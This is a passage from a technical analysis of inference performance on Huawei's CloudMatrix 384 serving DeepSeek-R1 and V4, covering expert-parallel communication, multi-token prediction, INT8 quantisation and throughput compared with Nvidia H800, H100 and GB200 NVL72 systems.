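At EP256, CloudMatrix is 22% faster than the H800 at dispatch and 59% faster at combine. But its bandwidth falls more steeply as the group grows, dropping 24% in dispatch and 21% in combine between EP8 and EP256, compared with about 15% and 13% on the H800.

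The two systems seem to have different bottlenecks. DeepEP uses nearly 80% of each H800's network link of about 50 GB/s, so it has little room to improve. On the H800, combine carries almost twice as much data as dispatch and takes almost twice as long. On CloudMatrix at EP256, the two take about the same time despite the difference in data, and dispatch reaches only about a third of the 150 GB/s that Hu and colleagues measured between nodes. Much of the time must therefore be spent on something other than moving data.

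Dispatch includes converting the data to INT8, which reduces the amount sent. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports tests of a separate implementation at EP128, in which this conversion made dispatch slower than combine for small batches. Above 32 tokens per die, sending less data saved more time than the conversion took.

*UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dispatch comparison with a later version of DeepEP, which DeepSeek had sped up for small groups by making more use of the links inside each server. At EP16, CloudMatrix was only slightly faster than the H800, taking 103 µs against 118 µs. At EP256, the result hardly changed from the earlier comparison, with CloudMatrix taking 151 µs and the H800 194 µs. CloudMatrix therefore keeps its advantage for the large groups that CloudMatrix-Infer uses in decode.

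### Overlapping two half-batches in decode

CloudMatrix-Infer also splits batches in half during decode. Two thirds of each die's cores work on attention for one half, while the remaining third handles dispatch, the experts and combine for the other. Each job takes about 600 µs, so neither half waits long for the other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had suggested much the same division, with fewer cores for the experts.

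The gain is much smaller than in prefill, at 5.8% with a batch of 64, 9.4% with 96 and 6.9% with 128. Overlapping can only save time that the chips would otherwise spend waiting for data, and UB has already removed much of that wait. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving system, reported a 35% gain on H100s, which communicate over a slower network. Splitting the cores also makes each job run more slowly than it would with the whole die.

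### Guessing a token ahead

With multi-token prediction (MTP), each decode step processes each user's latest confirmed token and a guess at the one after it. If the guess is right, the step produces two tokens for that user instead of one. Zuo and colleagues assume that 70% of guesses are right, so each step produces an average of 1.7 tokens per user.

Processing the extra token makes the step longer. With a batch of 96, the time per layer rises from 874 to 1,260 µs, or by 44%. The net gain in throughput is therefore

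1.7 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.18, or 18%.

The gain from MTP depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of its guesses are right. If only half were right, the gain would be 4%, and if fewer than 44% were, MTP would slow the system down.

The measured gain ranged from 6% to 49% across batch sizes and was largest for small batches. A gain of 49% implies that the step became only about 14% longer. When a die has few tokens to process, it spends much of its time on work that doesn't grow with their number, such as reading parameters from memory, so an extra token adds little time. An extra token adds more time in a large batch because the die is already busy.

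To get these gains, Huawei had to stop the CPU from interrupting the work. In a simple version of MTP, the CPU launches the guess and the check separately and helps choose the output token after each one. Each launch takes 0.6 to 0.8 milliseconds. CloudMatrix-Infer moves the token choice onto the NPU and prepares the necessary data at the start of the step, so the CPU can queue the next piece of work while the NPU runs the current one.

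### What later work found

Two papers from 2026 support the idea that the software left much of the network unused. Liu and colleagues, from Nanjing University and Huawei, studied why dispatch takes so long and found that cores spent much of their time waiting for each other. When some experts were much busier than others, waiting and signalling took up around 70% of the operation.

Their library reduces this partly by putting the signal inside the data. UB guarantees that a block of 512 bytes arrives all at once, so the sender can use 32 bytes as a flag and the other 480 for data. When a die receives the flag, it has also received the data. The library also has some cores count tokens while others send them, and gives each core a mix of nearby and distant destinations. At EP256, dispatch time fell from 151 to 112 µs, and the largest drop in their tests was 52.4%.

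The effect on users was much smaller, with the time per output token (TPOT) falling by at most 11.1%. Dispatch is only one part of a decode step, and speeding it up doesn't remove delays elsewhere in the software.

Hu and colleagues found another problem that affects the overlapping of half-batches. A die needs about 24 of its 48 vector cores to reach 95% of UB's peak bandwidth. CloudMatrix-Infer gives only 16 to the half of the batch that is communicating, and giving it more would slow attention for the other half.

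StrataCL, their library, avoids this by returning to the copy engine. Vector cores instruct the engine directly, without the CPU, and then go back to calculating. In a test of a standard data exchange, this made the transfer 9% slower but cut the time it occupied the cores by more than 95%. StrataCL also avoids unnecessary copying by making memory accessible to other chips as soon as a program allocates it. It divides transfers among cores by how long they should take, which cut the gap between the fastest and slowest cores from 43% to under 5%.

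At EP32, in low-latency mode, StrataCL raised dispatch bandwidth from 61 to 107 GB/s and combine bandwidth from 68 to 108 GB/s. Hu and colleagues then used it to serve a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 192 dies, and got 1.9 times the throughput they got with Huawei's standard communication library. Avoiding copies raised throughput to 1.4 times the baseline, dividing the transfers better raised it to 1.7 times, and using the copy engine raised it to 1.9 times.

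CloudMatrix-Infer already had its own optimised operations, so it would probably gain less than this. Most of the improvement seems to have come before decoding began. For the slowest 1% of requests, TTFT fell by more than half, but TPOT fell by only about 9%, close to what Liu and colleagues found.

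## How fast does it serve DeepSeek, and what do the figures show?

In Huawei's June 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1, each prefill NPU processed 5,655 tokens a second, and each decode NPU generated 1,943. These speeds are roughly the same as those of Nvidia's H100 and H800. Published results for the GB200 NVL72, from Nvidia's next generation, are at least three times higher per chip.

### The June 2025 test

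The abstract of the paper by Zuo and colleagues gives a higher prefill speed, 6,688 tokens a second per NPU. This is the projected speed if the router spread tokens perfectly evenly over the experts. The measured speed was 15% lower.

Decode throughput is the number of users an NPU serves at once divided by the time each of them waits for a token (TPOT):

96 users ÷ 0.0494 seconds ≈ 1,943 tokens a second.

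Adding users raises throughput, but it also makes each step longer, so every user's answer appears more slowly. The results show how steep the trade-off is:

| Prompt + answer (tokens) | Users per NPU | TPOT | Tokens/s per NPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 + 1,024 | 128 | 46.8 ms | 2,733 |
| 2,048 + 256 | 112 | 47.4 ms | 2,360 |
| 4,096 + 256 | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 |
| 4,096 + 256 | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 |
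| 4,096 + 256 | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 |

At a time per output token (TPOT) of 49.4 ms, each user gets about 20 tokens a second. Lowering TPOT to 14.9 ms raises that to 67 tokens a second but cuts the NPU's total output by 72%. Shorter conversations increase total output because their KV caches take up less memory, which leaves room for more users.

Zuo and colleagues measured prefill and decode separately, and a real service could not sustain both speeds at once with the prompts and answers they tested. At the measured rate, the 96 prefill NPUs could read about 133 new prompts of 4,096 tokens each second. To keep the 160 decode NPUs busy at that rate, answers would have to average about 2,300 tokens, but those in the test had 256. A service with such short answers would need far more prefill NPUs to keep the decode NPUs busy.

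### Is it more efficient than the H100 and H800?

Zuo and colleagues compare their results with figures that DeepSeek published for the H800 and that SGLang's developers published for the H100. The last column of this table, which is not in their paper, divides each decode speed by the chip's memory bandwidth.

| Speed per chip | Prefill, tokens/s | Prefill per TFLOPS | Decode, tokens/s | Decode per TFLOPS | Decode per TB/s |
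|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, H800 (blog post) | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| DeepSeek, H800 (profiling run) | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |
| SGLang, H100, perfect balance | 7,417 | 3.75 | – | – | – |
| CloudMatrix-Infer | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| CloudMatrix-Infer, perfect balance | 6,688 | 4.45 | – | – | – |

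In raw speed, CloudMatrix beats only the figures from DeepSeek's blog post. Huawei's claim of superior efficiency depends on dividing speed by each chip's TFLOPS, which adjusts for the 910C's slower arithmetic. The 910C has about 1,500 TFLOPS in INT8, while the Nvidia chips have about 1,980 in FP8.

This is a reasonable measure for prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and the claim is mostly right. CloudMatrix is 18% ahead of SGLang when both use their ordinary settings. DeepSeek's profiling run beats CloudMatrix's measured result, but Zuo and colleagues think the experts in DeepSeek's run may have been almost perfectly balanced. If so, the right comparison is with CloudMatrix's projected 4.45, which is 12% ahead of DeepSeek's result.

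The claim is much weaker for decode, which depends more on memory speed. The 910C has 24% less 8-bit computing power than the H100, but its memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s is only about 4% below the 3.35 TB/s that BestHub's *DeepSeek‑V4 Inference Cost Showdown* lists for the H100. Dividing decode throughput by TFLOPS therefore favours the 910C. If the H800 has the same bandwidth as the H100, dividing by bandwidth instead moves CloudMatrix from first to third of four.

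Bandwidth isn't a perfect measure either. In a later Huawei test, dispatch and combine took about 36% of a decode step and the central attention calculation took about 22%, so no single hardware figure explains the result. The 910C seems to decode about as efficiently as Nvidia's older chips.

Zuo and colleagues point out that the faster Nvidia results used a batch of 128, compared with 96 for CloudMatrix. But CloudMatrix needed the smaller batch to keep TPOT under 50 ms, a target that SGLang missed at 55.6 ms. Both SGLang's and CloudMatrix's results are based on the assumption that 70% of MTP guesses are right. If only half were right, CloudMatrix's throughput would fall to about 1,710 tokens a second and its TPOT would rise to 56 ms.

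### How does it compare with the GB200 NVL72?

Comparing CloudMatrix with the H100 and H800 leaves out most of Nvidia's recent progress. SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek-R1 in FP8 on the GB200 NVL72 and on the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. When both gave each user 65 tokens a second, the GB200 NVL72 had 5.7 times the throughput per chip.

The closest match to Huawei's test comes from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, in the same month. Its *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports a decode speed of 7,583 tokens a second per GPU with 2,000-token prompts, 3.2 times CloudMatrix's 2,360 with prompts of about the same length. The GB200 result didn't use MTP, though LMSYS doesn't give an exact TPOT.

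CloudMatrix has far more chips, so the whole machine would still produce more. If every chip did decode, 384 NPUs would generate about 906,000 tokens a second and 72 GPUs about 546,000. The ratio is 1.66, almost exactly that of the two machines' BF16 speeds.

That lead shrank within months. In a follow-up that September, LMSYS reached 9,087 tokens a second per GPU in the usual formats and 13,386 with the experts in FP4. The FP4 result used 1,408 users per GPU, which implies a slow TPOT of about 105 ms, but LMSYS found that cutting the batch to 768 reduced throughput by only about a tenth. That works out to about 12,000 tokens a second per GPU at a TPOT of 64 ms, or 870,000 for the full rack. The rack would therefore nearly match CloudMatrix's throughput with a fifth of the chips.

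A more recent result has both a known TPOT and the same prompt and answer lengths as one of Huawei's tests. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports measurements from May 2026, in FP4 and with MTP. It counts prompt and answer tokens together and divides by all the GPUs, including those for prefill. One set-up had 24 GPUs, 16 of them for decode, and handled 12,660 tokens a second per GPU. Half of those were answer tokens, so each decode GPU produced

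12,660 × 24 ÷ 2 ÷ 16 ≈ 9,500 tokens a second.

The next table compares these results. The last column divides each machine's estimated total power evenly among its chips, which gives 1.46 kW per NPU and 2.01 kW per GPU.

| Decode test | Format of the experts | Prompt (tokens) | TPOT | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix, June 2025 | INT8 | 2,048 | 47 ms | 2,360 | 1,620 |
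| GB200, June 2025 | FP8 | 2,000 | not given | 7,583 | 3,770 |
| GB200, September 2025 | FP8 | 2,000 | not given | 9,087 | 4,510 |
| GB200, September 2025 | FP4 | 2,000 | about 105 ms | 13,386 | 6,650 |
| CloudMatrix, June 2025 | INT8 | 1,024 | 47 ms | 2,733 | 1,880 |
| GB200, May 2026 | FP4 | 1,024 | 23 ms | about 9,500 | about 4,700 |

In 8-bit formats, the GB200 produced 2.3 to 2.8 times as many tokens for the same power, a wider gap than the 1.8 or 1.9 times expected from the machines' memory bandwidth. In the 2026 test, it produced 2.5 times as many while writing each answer twice as fast, but it had the advantages of a 4-bit format and almost a year of extra software work.

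Results for complete systems are harder to compare. The US cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs of a GB200 NVL72 in MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark, and sustained 441,740 output tokens a second. That is 6,496 per GPU, with 16,384 requests in progress and about 27 tokens a second for each request. CloudMatrix's decode output, averaged over all 256 NPUs in Huawei's test, is about 1,210 tokens a second per NPU, but the workloads differed and Huawei's test never ran as one complete service.

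Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, widens the gap again. CoreWeave reports that it generates ten times as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72 at the same speed per user.

### Does INT8 make the answers worse?

CloudMatrix's speed is useful only if converting DeepSeek-R1 from FP8 to INT8 doesn't damage its answers. INT8 has only 256 evenly spaced values, so a few unusually large numbers can stretch the scale so far that different ordinary numbers round to the same value. To reduce this error without retraining the model, Huawei and SiliconFlow give each token and each output channel of the weights its own scale, apply simple transformations that spread out extreme values, and keep the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits.

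Zuo and colleagues ran the same 16 benchmarks on the converted INT8 model and on DeepSeek's paid service. The INT8 model scored lower than the service on eleven and higher on five. The largest drop was 0.73 percentage points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese, and the largest gain was 2.13 points, on Chinese exam questions. Conversion is unlikely to make a model better at exams, so that gain suggests that differences this small are mostly noise.

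There is therefore fairly good evidence that INT8 does little harm on mathematics, coding and exam-style questions, but none of the 16 benchmarks is designed to test very long prompts, where small errors might build up more.

### Huawei's commercial service

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* describes xDeepServe, the system that runs Huawei Cloud's paid model service. The xDeepServe Team reports that it reached a decode speed of 2,400 tokens a second per NPU at a TPOT of 50 ms with two different layouts.

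In the simpler layout, each of 288 dies handles both attention and experts for 60 users. The other layout uses all 768 dies and separates the two jobs, with 480 for attention and 288 for experts. In every layer, tokens travel from the attention dies to the expert dies and back. The jobs are separated because attention takes longer as conversations grow, while the experts' work depends only on the number of tokens. An operator serving long conversations can therefore add attention dies without adding expert dies.

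The team divides the 480 attention dies into three groups that take turns sending work to the experts to keep them busy. Decode reached 2,400 tokens a second per NPU whether or not attention and the experts ran on separate dies, so the test shows that the separation works across a full supernode but not that it makes decode faster.

The figure of 2,400 looks like a 24% improvement on CloudMatrix-Infer's 1,943, but most of the difference probably comes from the test conditions. In the simpler layout a decode step takes 95 ms, including a short gap before the next one. The xDeepServe Team found that 90% of MTP guesses were right, so each step produced 1.9 tokens per user:

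95 ms ÷ 1.9 = 50 ms per token.

With the 70% that Zuo and colleagues assumed, TPOT would be 56 ms and throughput about 2,150 tokens a second. The conversations were also shorter, with 2,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, so the prompt and the text generated so far totaled about 3,000 tokens halfway through an answer. CloudMatrix-Infer reached 2,360 tokens a second with 2,048-token prompts.

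The 90% figure may be higher than ordinary users would see. The system always chose the most likely next token, which makes guessing easier. The test also forced every answer to continue to 2,000 tokens even if the model had finished, and text produced after a natural stopping point is often repetitive and so easy to predict.

A sample from the commercial service is a better guide to what customers get. The sampled system used 128 NPUs, half for prefill and half for decode, with prompts that averaged 13,000 tokens and answers that averaged 2,100. Users waited 900 ms for the first token and 34.8 ms for each one after that. Each user's answer appeared faster than in the benchmarks, even though the workload was much harder. But the team doesn't say how many users the system was serving, so we can't work out its throughput. The system also used only a third of a supernode, with the experts spread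 over 128 dies for decode, compared with 320 in Huawei's best-known test.

### What happened when an outsider tried

Huawei's engineers tuned both systems. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes what a user outside the company can expect. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two models based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's 2026 model, on a single server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Each device had 64 GB of memory, the same as one 910C die, so the server probably contained eight dual-die NPUs, like one node of a CloudMatrix.

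Yu used the public Ascend version of vLLM, an open-source serving system, and had to make twelve changes to its code before both models worked. Some faults were hard to notice because the system started normally but then failed on the first real prompt or produced wrong results without reporting an error. Under heavy load, hardware-level errors sometimes stopped the service, so Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. MTP was so unreliable that turning it off was the safest choice.

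Performance was also disappointing. Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six, while dozens of requests queued. Both models eventually gave correct results. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable but that the engineering work costs more than the machines.

The study used different software from Huawei's and didn't test a full supernode, so it doesn't contradict Huawei's figures. Many of the twelve changes concerned a model that also reads images, and Yu expects later versions to fix several of the faults. SGLang's documentation now has settings for V4-Flash on eight and 16 NPUs of the 910C's server line, with a 50 ms target and token guessing switched on. Its benchmark for eight NPUs sends up to 160 requests at once but gives no measured throughput, so it doesn't show how much of the gap has closed.

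### DeepSeek V4 on CloudMatrix 384

There is still no published figure for DeepSeek V4 on CloudMatrix 384 comparable to those for R1. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its whole range of supernodes was "fully adapted" to run it, according to *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen). But DeepSeek expected limited throughput until supernodes with the newer Ascend 950PR shipped in large numbers. The detailed Huawei analysis in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) covers another newer chip, the 950DT.

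V4 is also a worse fit for the 910C than for those chips. DeepSeek distributes it with experts in a 4-bit format and attention in 8-bit floating point, and the 910C can't calculate in either. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, 910C servers need a version converted to INT8, while the 950DT runs the original. The larger V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, needs at least two servers of eight NPUs each, even with 4-bit weights.

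China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* (2026) lists speeds of 6,688 and 1,943 tokens a second per NPU for V4-Pro. These exactly match the R1 figures from a year earlier, so they are almost certainly the R1 results relabeled as V4-Pro's.

The same article credits Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions with further training of V4-Pro on CloudMatrix 384 in June 2026. The underlying work appears to be *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, though Huawei's part in it is unclear. The paper covers training, so it gives no serving speed, but it supports two findings from the serving tests. Expert traffic took only 7.6% of the time in the profiled training step, which the team attributes to the supernode's fast network. Software also made a large difference. Training used 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed with a public recipe and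 34.22% after the team's own tuning.
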